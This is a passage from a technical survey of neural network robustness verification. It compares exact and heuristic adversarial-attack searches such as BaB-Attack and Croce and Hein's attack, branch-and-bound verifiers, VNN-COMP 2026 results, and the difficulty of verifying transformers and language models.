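*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between annealing hardware and a conventional solver, with the aim of producing proofs. The hardware proposes an activation pattern, and the solver checks whether any permitted input produces it. If none does, the solver returns a constraint that excludes the conflicting part of the pattern. The encoding numbers the pieces of each unit's function in binary, so k pieces need about log₂ k binary variables instead of k. On an MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, this halved the number of binary variables compared with an encoding that uses two per ReLU, but the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues already needs only one. The saving is larger for low-bit networks, whose units have more than two output levels. A unit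 with 16 levels would need four binary variables instead of 16.

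## BaB-Attack and the search for inputs that gradient attacks miss

Searching over activation patterns also works for ordinary ReLU networks. Each pattern defines a region in which the network is linear, so a solver can find the best point in that region exactly. There are far too many regions to check them all, so some attacks search only those that look promising. These attacks are much faster than a complete search, but they cannot prove that no adversarial example exists.

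### Exact steps inside one region

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, look for the nearest adversarial example in L2. For one region and one wrong class, they solve

minimise the L2 distance from x to x′, subject to x′ lying in the region and in the pixel range, and the wrong class scoring at least as high as the correct one.

Both scores are linear within the region, and each hidden unit adds one linear inequality to the region's definition. The result is a convex quadratic program, which solvers handle quickly. With the L1 or L∞ norm, it would be a linear program.

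Croce and Hein choose the next region at random because there are usually too many neighbouring regions to check them all. The solution usually lies where many sides of the current region meet, and the number of neighbours at such a point grows exponentially with the number of sides. They draw a point near the best adversarial example so far and solve the program in the region that contains it. They also draw points around several other examples, up to 1.5 times as far from the original image as the best one, so that the search does not depend on a single neighbourhood. The attack starts from an example found by DeepFool and checks at most about 1,500 regions per image.

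In the small network from the first section, gradient ascent from x = 0.2 moved left and never reached class B, which begins at about 0.767. If the random search draws the point 0.9, it lands in the region from 0.8 to 1, where the nearest class B input is 0.8, at a distance of 0.6 from the start. The search draws its next point near 0.8, with a good chance of landing between 0.6 and 0.8. In that region, the program returns the nearest class B input overall, at about 0.767. The search only has to draw a point in the right region, so it can succeed even though the gradient at 0.2 leads away from class B.

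To check the attack against exact optima, Croce and Hein trained two small MNIST networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 units and one with layers of 50 and 15. They computed the true minimum distortion for 50 test images with their own version of Tjeng and colleagues' integer program. The table shows how much each attack's distance exceeded that minimum.

| Attack | One layer, average | One layer, worst image | Two layers, average | Two layers, worst image |
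|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CW | 2.7% | 45% | 6.9% | 45% |
| L-BFGS | 27% | 129% | 1.8% | 35% |
| DeepFool | 12% | 61% | 14% | 60% |

The best gradient attack on each network (CW on the first, L-BFGS on the second) came close to the optimum for about 70% of the images but was noticeably farther away for the other 30%. The new attack found the exact minimum every time, in about 2 seconds per image on the first network and less than half a second on the second. The integer program took over 1,000 seconds, though Croce and Hein say their implementation of it may not have been the best possible.

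These networks have at most 65 ReLUs and so probably few regions near each image, which makes a perfect score less impressive. Croce and Hein also tested 18 larger networks, with one to ten hidden layers of 1,024 units each. On 16 of them, CW's adversarial examples were on average 1.3% to 9.0% farther from the original images than the new attack's. On the two MNIST networks with ten layers, CW's were slightly closer on average, but on one of these networks CW found no adversarial example for 61 of 500 images.

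The new attack was clearly not exact on these larger networks. On one MNIST network, CW found a closer example for about 17% of the images, and in one case CW's example was less than half as far from the image as the new attack's. Croce and Hein took the 79 images on which CW had the clearest advantage and reran their attack repeatedly, starting each run from the previous result. After seven runs, it had found a closer example than CW for 24 of them, and it was still improving.

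Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, moved the method to graphics processors (GPUs). They solved each quadratic program only approximately, without storing the region's inequalities. This let them attack convolutional and residual networks with up to 2.8 million units, although they checked only 400 or 500 regions per image. They report that PGD, DeepFool and CW sometimes greatly overestimate robustness in L2, especially for networks trained to resist L∞ changes and for provably robust networks.

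### Near misses as starting points

BaB-Attack uses branch and bound to choose which activation patterns to examine, rather than drawing regions at random. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for images on which ordinary attacks fail. Within a fixed L∞ budget, it tries to maximise the lead of a wrong class over the correct one, taking one wrong class at a time.

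The first candidate activation patterns come from PGD. BaB-Attack runs it from many starting points, chosen so that the network's outputs differ as much as possible. All these runs may fail, but some end at images where the wrong class is only just behind. BaB-Attack collects the best of these images in a pool and records their activation patterns, keeping only candidates whose patterns differ.

The pool is useful because an adversarial example probably shares most of its ReLU settings with the near misses. ReLUs that have the same setting in every near miss are likely to have it in an adversarial example too, so the search can concentrate on the others.

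### Scoring a partial pattern

Each case in branch and bound is a partial pattern, with some ReLUs fixed on or off and the rest left open. BaB-Attack computes an upper bound on the wrong class's lead to decide whether a case is worth searching. A linear program could compute this bound, but BaB-Attack uses bound propagation, which is much faster.

Bound propagation places each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top of the triangle in the LP relaxation, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is y ≥ αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1. To bound the output from above, the program works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. When it reaches the pixels, it has a single linear function that is never below the network's output. Its maximum is easy to find because each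 pixel can be set separately.

In the small network, f = y₁ + 3y₂ − 5y₃, and x runs from 0 to 1. The upper lines for y₁ and y₂ are 0.4(1 − x) and 0.4x, and the lower line for y₃ is α(x − 0.8). Substituting them gives

f(x) ≤ 0.4(1 − x) + 1.2x − 5α(x − 0.8) = 0.4 + 4α + (0.8 − 5α)x.

With α = 0, the right-hand side is largest at x = 1, and the bound is 1.2. With α = 0.16, the coefficient of x is zero and the bound is 1.04, the same value the LP relaxation gave in the first section. With α = 1, the bound is 4.4, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

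The same calculation scores partial patterns. Class B needs f ≥ 0.5.

| Case | Best α | Upper bound on f | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ReLU fixed | 0.16 | 1.04 | Class B is possible |
| y₂ off | 0 | 0.4 | Discard |
| y₂ on | 0.52 | 0.68 | Class B is possible |

In a real network, every unstable ReLU has its own α, and the program improves them all by gradient steps. Unlike a gradient attack, this search can stop at any point and still give a valid answer, because any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the best α values give the same bound as the linear program if both use the same limits l and u. Bound propagation can do better than the linear program because it can tighten the limits inside the network while it improves the α values, whereas the linear program keeps those limits fixed.

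The calculation uses multiplications and additions like those that run the network, so a GPU can bound thousands of cases at once. Xu and colleagues report that branch and bound with this method was about 30 times faster than a basic version that used linear programs, and up to 3 times faster than the best complete verifiers of the time.

Simple bound propagation doesn't detect when the fixed ReLU settings contradict each other. If all three ReLUs in the small network are on, the output formula becomes 2.6 − 3x, and the bound is 2.6 at x = 0. But y₁ is on only when x is below 0.4, and y₂ only when x is above 0.6, so no input has this pattern. No ReLUs are left to split, so the bound alone can't rule the case out. Xu and colleagues therefore solve a linear program when they need to check whether a case is possible.

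BaB-Attack uses a later verifier, α,β-CROWN, which uses weights called β to include the fixed settings in the bound. In the example, the settings require 0.4 − x ≥ 0 and x − 0.6 ≥ 0. Adding β times each expression keeps the bound valid for every input that meets both conditions. The two expressions add up to −0.2, so a large enough β lowers the bound until the case can be ruled out.

### From promising cases to an image

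BaB-Attack splits on eight ReLUs at a time, which gives 2⁸ = 256 cases, and bounds them all in one batch. It discards every case in which the bound shows that the wrong class cannot win. The GPU's memory limits how many of the remaining cases it can keep, so it draws a limited number at random, with probability proportional to exp(0.1 × bound). A case in which the wrong class could lead by up to 25 is therefore about seven times as likely to be chosen first as one in which it could lead by only 5. BaB-Attack then splits each chosen case into another 256 and repeats the process.

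This is a beam search, which goes deep quickly by following only a few branches. Verifiers usually split the case with the worst bound first, producing a wide, shallow tree. That suits a proof, which has to close every case, but an attack needs only one complete pattern, and complete patterns are at the bottom of the tree.

After a few rounds, before it has fixed every ReLU, BaB-Attack passes the most promising cases to a MILP solver with the chosen ReLUs already fixed. It also fixes the ReLUs that have the same state in all the near misses in the pool, a step known as diving. The remaining program is much smaller than the original, and the solver has a time limit of between 30 seconds and 6 minutes, depending on the network.

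A second search starts from the near misses. It takes a candidate's complete pattern of ReLU settings, frees the ReLUs whose settings differ across the pool, and uses the solver to find the best image with the others held fixed. For example, if a network has 1,000 unstable ReLUs and 950 of them have the same setting in every candidate, the solver has to decide only 50. Those 50 still have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of settings, which is why this is called a large neighbourhood search. A gradient step from the same candidate would help little, since PGD has already stopped there.

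In both searches, the solver chooses the pixel values together with the states of the ReLUs that are not yet fixed, so its solution includes an image. If every ReLU is fixed, a linear program finds the pixels with the largest lead in that region. Running the image through the network then shows whether the label has changed. If the label has not changed but the lead is close to zero, the search adds the image to the pool as a possible new starting point. The beam search runs on the GPU, and the neighbourhood search runs on CPU cores.

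Fischetti and Jo had suggested combining gradient search with a solver in a similar way, but did not test it. BaB-Attack shows that the idea works on much larger networks than theirs.

### Images that strong attacks had failed to break

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on several networks, using the 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 for each. They first ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, or up to 500,000 gradient steps per image. One version targets each wrong class in turn, and the other chooses starting points that produce different network outputs.

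They also ran AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. The third, FAB, follows the boundary between classes, and the fourth, Square, changes random square patches without using gradients. Because these methods fail in different ways, AutoAttack is a much harder test than the single PGD run that Tjeng and colleagues compared with MIPVerify.

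Next, Zhang and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove the surviving images robust. They call an image hard if no attack had broken it and the verifier could not prove it robust. They gave the hard images to BaB-Attack and, separately, to the MILP solver Gurobi, with a limit of one hour each. The average times cover only successful attacks.

| Network | Budget | Hard images | Broken by Gurobi | Average time | Broken by BaB-Attack | Average time |
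|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, MNIST | 0.3 | 47 | 20 | 66 s | 20 | 36 s |
| B, MNIST | 0.3 | 616 | 20 | 2,210 s | 32 | 167 s |
| C, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 151 | 3 | 989 s | 3 | 55 s |
| D, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 265 | 1 | 867 s | 1 | 96 s |
| E, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 914 | 3 | 1,852 s | 6 | 108 s |
| F, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9 | 938 s | 26 | 66 s |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 hard images and Gurobi broke 56. BaB-Attack was also 9 to 18 times faster, except on network A. Both methods had eight processor cores, but BaB-Attack also had a GPU, so part of its advantage comes from hardware that Gurobi could not use. Gurobi had tight limits l and u from the verifier, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention giving it the near misses as starting solutions, which might have helped.

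Six further attacks did much worse on the same images. Square, run for far more steps than in AutoAttack, succeeded on seven. A setting of AutoAttack that uses more compute succeeded on two, as did an attack that optimises over a distribution of images. The other three succeeded on none.

These results limit the share of vulnerable images that the strong attacks could have missed. On network A, the strong attacks broke 1,576 images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, and BaB-Attack broke 20 more. Even if the 27 remaining hard images all have adversarial examples, the strong attacks missed 2.9% of the vulnerable images. On network B, the share could be from 1.4% to 21%, because 584 images remain unbroken.

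Network B has the same layout as the small convolutional network for which MIPVerify decided every image at a budget of 0.1, but it was trained adversarially and was tested at a budget of 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues also included the CIFAR-10 residual network with over 100,000 ReLUs, on which MIPVerify had left 31 images undecided. The published counts imply that newer attacks found adversarial inputs for 27 of these and the newer verifier proved three robust. That left one hard image, too few for a comparison.

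Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of BaB-Attack by switching them on one at a time. On network B, a beam search that chose its cases at random found adversarial inputs for 4 images, and one guided by the bounds found them for 6. Adding diving to the guided search raised this to 10. Adding the neighbourhood search instead raised it to 31, and all the parts together reached 32. Most of the success on this network therefore came from using a solver to improve near misses, not from searching down the tree. On network A the bounds helped more, raising the number from 8 to 16, and the neighbourhood search added the remaining 4.

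### What a failed search means

When BaB-Attack fails, the image may be robust or may have an adversarial example in a part of the tree that the search never reached. Suppose the bounds prove that 200 of the first 256 cases contain no adversarial example, and BaB-Attack follows 10 of the other 56. The 46 it drops could still contain one. The 10 it follows could too, because diving fixes more ReLUs without proving that their other settings can be ruled out, and the solver has a time limit.

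An exact search must rule out all 56 cases to prove that the image is robust. If it runs out of time, it still gives an upper bound on the wrong class's lead across all permitted images. BaB-Attack gives no such bound for the cases it has dropped.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a beam search could also become complete if it went back to the cases it dropped. They did not do this, because visiting them all would often take too much time and memory.

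When BaB-Attack failed on networks A, B, E and F, it still brought the wrong class closer to winning than PGD or AutoAttack did. This shows that BaB-Attack searched better, but not that the label can change, because the true maximum of the wrong class's lead may still be below zero.

BaB-Attack makes sense as a last step, after faster attacks have broken most of the vulnerable images and a verifier has proved many others robust. It often takes minutes per image, while a gradient attack takes seconds. Zhang and colleagues intend it for networks whose robustness must be known precisely, not for large vision models that verifiers cannot handle.

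### Reaching counterexamples sooner in a complete search

A verifier can also find an adversarial example sooner by examining its cases in a better order. It drops no cases, so if no adversarial example exists, it can still prove that.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, give each open case the score

½ × (number of fixed ReLUs / total number of ReLUs) + ½ × (bound on the lead / highest such bound).

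A high bound suggests that the wrong class may win. The number of fixed ReLUs matters because fixing more makes the relaxation more accurate, so a bound that is still positive is less likely to be a false alarm. But in a network with 6,000 ReLUs, fixing 60 adds only 0.005 to the score, so the order depends almost entirely on the bound unless two cases have nearly equal bounds.

Fukuda and colleagues' program, ABONN, descends the tree from the top and usually takes the branch with the higher score, but a bonus for rarely visited branches stops it from ignoring the others. They compared it with a breadth-first search, which examines cases in the order they arise. On three CIFAR-10 networks, ABONN solved 248 of 336 problems within 1,000 seconds each, compared with 76 for the breadth-first search. On two MNIST networks, it solved slightly fewer, 149 against 154. They report a largest speed-up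 of 24.7 times for CIFAR-10 in their abstract but mention 20 to 80 times in their results, so the largest speed-up is unclear.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score in a program called Oliva, which has two versions. The greedy version always examines the case with the highest score. The other uses simulated annealing, so it often chooses at random early on and follows the score more strictly as time passes. The table shows how many problems each method solved within 1,000 seconds and the greedy version's median speed-up over the breadth-first search.

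| Network | ReLUs | Problems | Breadth-first | Greedy | Annealing | Median speed-up, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 512 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, four layers | 1,024 | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 3,172 | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 | 3.0 |

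Across all five networks, the greedy version's median speed-up over the breadth-first search was 2.2. The largest was 81, but in the worst case the greedy version was about 50 times slower. As expected, the gain came mainly from problems that have an adversarial example. For robust images, the two methods generally took about the same time, since both have to rule out every case.

Breadth-first search is a weak baseline. If verifiers usually split the case with the worst bound first, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues say, they already use nearly the same order as the greedy version of Oliva. Oliva and ABONN also both solved far more CIFAR-10 problems than α,β-CROWN, but on machines with eight processor cores and no listed GPU. α,β-CROWN relies on a GPU for its speed, so these results are little evidence of how it would compare on suitable hardware.

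The problems also differ from those in the BaB-Attack experiment, where Zhang, Wang and colleagues used only images on which a million gradient steps and AutoAttack had both failed. Neither of the 2025 studies reports how many of its adversarial examples PGD or AutoAttack would have found, and a gradient attack might have found many of them within seconds.

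## What exact search can handle now, from the verification competition

Verifiers are hard to compare when one runs on unsuitable hardware, as α,β-CROWN did in the ABONN and Oliva experiments. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, reduces this problem. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between a machine with a graphics processor and one with more processor cores. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, from July 2026.

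### What counts as an answer

Each problem consists of a network, a region of permitted inputs, a property the outputs should have, and a time limit. A tool can return a counterexample (an input in the region whose output violates the property), report that it has proved the property for the whole region, give up, or run out of time. If the property is that an image keeps its label, a counterexample is an adversarial example.

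A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the tool is right more than 15 times out of 16. Speed earns no bonus. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the claimed counterexample through the network and accept it if it violates the property. A false proof therefore goes unpenalised if no tool finds a counterexample.

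Research groups or companies propose the problems in related sets called benchmarks. The best tool on a benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. In the main track, time limits range from about 20 seconds to 20 minutes per problem.

Teams may adjust their settings for each benchmark, so the results show what a tool can do when experts tune it. The teams also vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose 7 of the 24 in 2026.

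### The leading tools

The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems and 13 tools. The table shows the five highest-ranked tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth. The highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 694 |
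| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 736 |
| NNV | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,382 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,822 |

α,β-CROWN left only 6% of the problems without a correct answer. Nearly a third of all problems come from a single benchmark with very small networks, safeNLP, and without it the share is 9%. Of the 209 problems on which α,β-CROWN failed, 190 come from five image-classification benchmarks.

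α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound with bound propagation on a graphics processor, as BaB-Attack does, but it keeps every case that it has not ruled out. For smaller networks it still uses the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues, with limits l and u from bound propagation. PyRAT also uses branch and bound, splitting either the input region or the ReLUs. NeuralSAT adds the way SAT solvers learn from contradictions.

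Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It combines mostly known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

α,β-CROWN also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its developers had just added a method that cuts away the parts of a case's input region where no counterexample can lie, and tightens the limits for what remains. On one group of control problems, they say, this can reduce the total running time by more than half.

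A verifier can need to examine surprisingly few cases. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded α,β-CROWN's searches on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and reported tree sizes between 163 and 2,535 cases. They found that the bound nearly always improves as the search fixes more ReLUs, so there is little need to compute it after every split. If a case can be closed once 20 ReLUs are fixed, checking after each ReLU takes 20 bound computations. Trying 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 fixed ReLUs and then searching between 16 and 32 takes about 10. Ren and colleagues used this method, with a refinement that predicts where to look next, to cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

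### Which networks are within reach

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the 24 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | Fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
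| MetaRoom | Convolutional | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Binarised | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ViT | Transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

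A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, an ImageNet photograph classifier, is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. However, some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. In another benchmark, the networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 problems.

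With few inputs, a verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, in which many ReLUs are stable, whereas doing the same for 3,072 pixels would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. Some properties originally took days to check, and the checks for others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN often took about 2 seconds.

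One benchmark consists of 3-SAT formulas translated into ReLU networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools solved all 100 formulas, half of which are satisfiable. The formulas have at most 100 variables, few enough for an ordinary SAT solver to handle easily, so this result is consistent with the theorem.

The tools did badly on the binarised traffic-sign networks. None of them proved any property, and ten of the thirteen solved none of the 45 problems. Jia and Rinard verified small binarised networks in milliseconds, but those networks had special training and a special solver, and the traffic-sign networks apparently had neither.

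### How many counterexamples a gradient attack finds

Verifiers commonly begin with a quick search for counterexamples, because finding one makes a proof unnecessary. NNV first tries a fixed number of sample inputs, and N2v, a related tool, uses PGD. Ladner and colleagues do not report how many of each tool's counterexamples came from this first stage, but SuperSimple's results allow an estimate, because it only runs PGD and then tries to prove the property by bound propagation without branching.

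SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, or 85% of α,β-CROWN's total, but only 27% as many proofs. The 85% depends heavily on safeNLP, where both tools found all 662 counterexamples. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple found 345, compared with 520 for α,β-CROWN. More than half of that difference comes from six benchmarks on which SuperSimple solved nothing, perhaps for technical reasons. On the four benchmarks of ordinary image classifiers (CORA, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and one called Challenging Certified Training), SuperSimple found 205 and α,β-CROWN found 209.

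For ordinary image classifiers, PGD finds nearly all the counterexamples that the best verifier finds, and exact search mainly contributes proofs. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found all 33 of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also proved 127 properties. SuperSimple proved none because the benchmark's designers had removed every image that simple bound propagation could prove robust.

SoundnessBench, which deliberately hides counterexamples where PGD has difficulty finding them, gives the opposite result. SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 in 60 problems and Vibecheck found 39. It is unclear how many of these came from branching and how many from a stronger attack. N2v found 14, so the outcome also depends on how the attack is set up.

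The number of counterexamples also depends on how benchmark designers select problems. For the ViT benchmark, they removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and no tool found one for any of the remaining 200.

### Why one benchmark is nearly solved and another is not

MetaRoom tests whether an image classifier for indoor robots still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly. Three tools settled 99 of its 100 problems. On the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, proposed by Kaulen, only α,β-CROWN (38 of 60) and Vibecheck (33) settled more than half the problems. NeuralSAT was third with 20. About a third of the problems were not settled by any tool.

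The amount of change allowed explains the difference better than input dimension does. MetaRoom's camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, so most pixel values probably have a very narrow range and leave few ReLUs unstable. MetaRoom's images have 5,376 input values, more than the 3,072 of the CIFAR-10 images in the harder benchmark, so input dimension cannot explain why MetaRoom is easier.

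Training also affects what exact search can handle. The networks in the harder benchmark were trained to minimise a mixture of the loss on adversarial examples and an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by interval arithmetic. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Proved robust | Undecided |
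|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks trained for the larger budget, 8/255, are easier to verify, even though a larger budget makes more ReLUs unstable in any given network. This is probably because training for 8/255 has to give more weight to the interval bound, which favours stable ReLUs. This also lowers accuracy from about 84% to 57%.

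So many images are undecided at 2/255 that we can't tell whether the wide or the standard network is more robust. The wide network has fewer images proved robust, but its true adversarial accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network.

Only 5% of the 60,000 images were undecided after 1,000 seconds. The benchmark looks much harder because Kaulen chose difficult cases for it. Of the ten problems per network, three had timed out and three had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds.

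Another benchmark, Relusplitter, isolates the effect of unstable ReLUs by rewriting a network so that stable units become unstable but the outputs stay the same. For example, a unit whose weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3 is always on, so it outputs z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z, but each of its two ReLUs can be on or off. The benchmark's designers report that properties become harder to verify after such changes, so the difficulty depends partly on how a network is written, even when it computes the same function.

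### Attack time and proof time

In the published times for one of the two CIFAR-100 networks, SuperSimple's gradient attack took about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to find each counterexample, on a machine without a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN took 1.0 to 1.1 seconds to find each of its own. Its proofs took about 2.5 seconds for the easiest images and about 19 seconds for most of the others. Because every counterexample took less time than the quickest proof, α,β-CROWN almost certainly found them with an attack before it began to branch. It ran for the full 100 seconds on images it could not settle.

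Times vary much more in Challenging Certified Training. The results seem to be in the order Kaulen picked the problems, with ten in a row for each network. For one network, SuperSimple found the only known counterexample in 1.4 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds. α,β-CROWN's proofs for six of the other problems took 7, 15, 28, 181, 298 and 481 seconds, and no tool settled the remaining three.

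If that reading of the order is right, three of the 18 problems that timed out in Kaulen's own runs have counterexamples. Vibecheck found all three in less than 9 seconds each, and SuperSimple found two of them in 31 seconds or less. When a verifier times out, trying a different attack can therefore be more useful than searching for longer.

### Transformers

A transformer treats its input as a sequence of items, such as words or patches of an image, and uses a mechanism called attention to combine them. For each item i, the network computes three lists of numbers, qᵢ, kᵢ and vᵢ. Leaving out a scaling constant, the attention output for item i is

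Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ).

The weights wᵢⱼ come from a softmax in the middle of the network, where its exact values matter, so a verifier can't ignore it as it can the softmax at the end of an ordinary classifier. The formula also multiplies variables that depend on the input, first in qᵢ·kⱼ and again in wᵢⱼ vⱼ. Fixing every ReLU therefore no longer makes the network linear, and a MILP can only approximate it.

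Branch and bound still works, but one split makes a ReLU exactly linear, while no finite number of splits does the same for a product. For example, if x and y both lie between 0 and 1, their product at x = y = 0.5 is 0.25, but the tightest linear constraints allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 halves the largest possible width of this interval, and each further split halves it again. So a finite number of cases always suffices for a ReLU network, while for a transformer the search is guaranteed to finish only if the property holds or fails by some margin, though any proof it does finish is just as valid in principle.

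The ViT benchmark contains two image transformers, one with two layers and one with three. They have at most 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. One divides each image into 4 patches and the other into 16. Their designers replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. At a budget of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within 100 seconds each.

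A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs confirmation. The benchmark's designers warn that it can hardly expose false proofs, because they removed almost all images with adversarial examples. On other benchmarks ACT gave ten wrong answers, and on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

Exact search may be able to handle much larger transformers when the input has few dimensions. The cGAN benchmark joins a network that generates a road scene to one that estimates the distance of a vehicle in it, and together they have only five inputs. Its eight networks, some of which contain vision transformers, have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems, but Ladner and colleagues don't give separate sizes or results for the transformer versions. Among transformers in which every pixel can change, the two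 small ViT networks are the largest with complete results in the 2026 competition.

### Language models

A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than 90,000 times the size of the larger ViT network. Its inputs are also longer, so attention compares more pairs. An input of 16 patches gives 256 pairs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) gives about half a million in each attention unit of each layer, even though each token is compared only with itself and earlier ones. The verifier must bound additional products and exponentials for every pair.

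Text inputs add a further obstacle because a token can only be replaced by another token, not changed by a small amount like a pixel. If an attacker may replace one token in a 20-token prompt and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about a million possible prompts, and running the model on all of them would show whether any attack succeeds, without a verifier. With two replacements there are about 475 billion. A MILP could represent the choice with one binary variable for each token at each position, or a million in total, but it would also have to encode the model. Heuristic attacks search this space by trying promising replacements, so their failure to find an adversarial prompt does not prove that none exists.

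The safeNLP benchmark avoids both problems by verifying only a small network that takes its input from a language model. The language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, reduced here to 30, and a classifier with 128 ReLUs decides, for example, whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a robot. The designers rewrote each sentence in many ways that preserve its meaning and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing the resulting lists of numbers. A proof then covers every sentence whose numbers fall inside the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 61% of them. However, a counterexample is only a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence.

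Researchers give up completeness to verify whole language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers usually do this to handle large networks, and it applies CORA, one of the competition's tools, to language models. CORA starts with a region of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a simple shape that is guaranteed to contain every possible output. If the final shape contains no unsafe output, the property holds. If it does, this method on its own cannot determine whether the property holds, which is also true of other incomplete verifiers.

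## Rounding errors and the limits of a proof

A complete verifier can finish its search and still be wrong about the network people use, because verifiers and networks both run on computers that round numbers, and verifiers have bugs like other software. Such errors matter much more for a proof of robustness than for an adversarial example.

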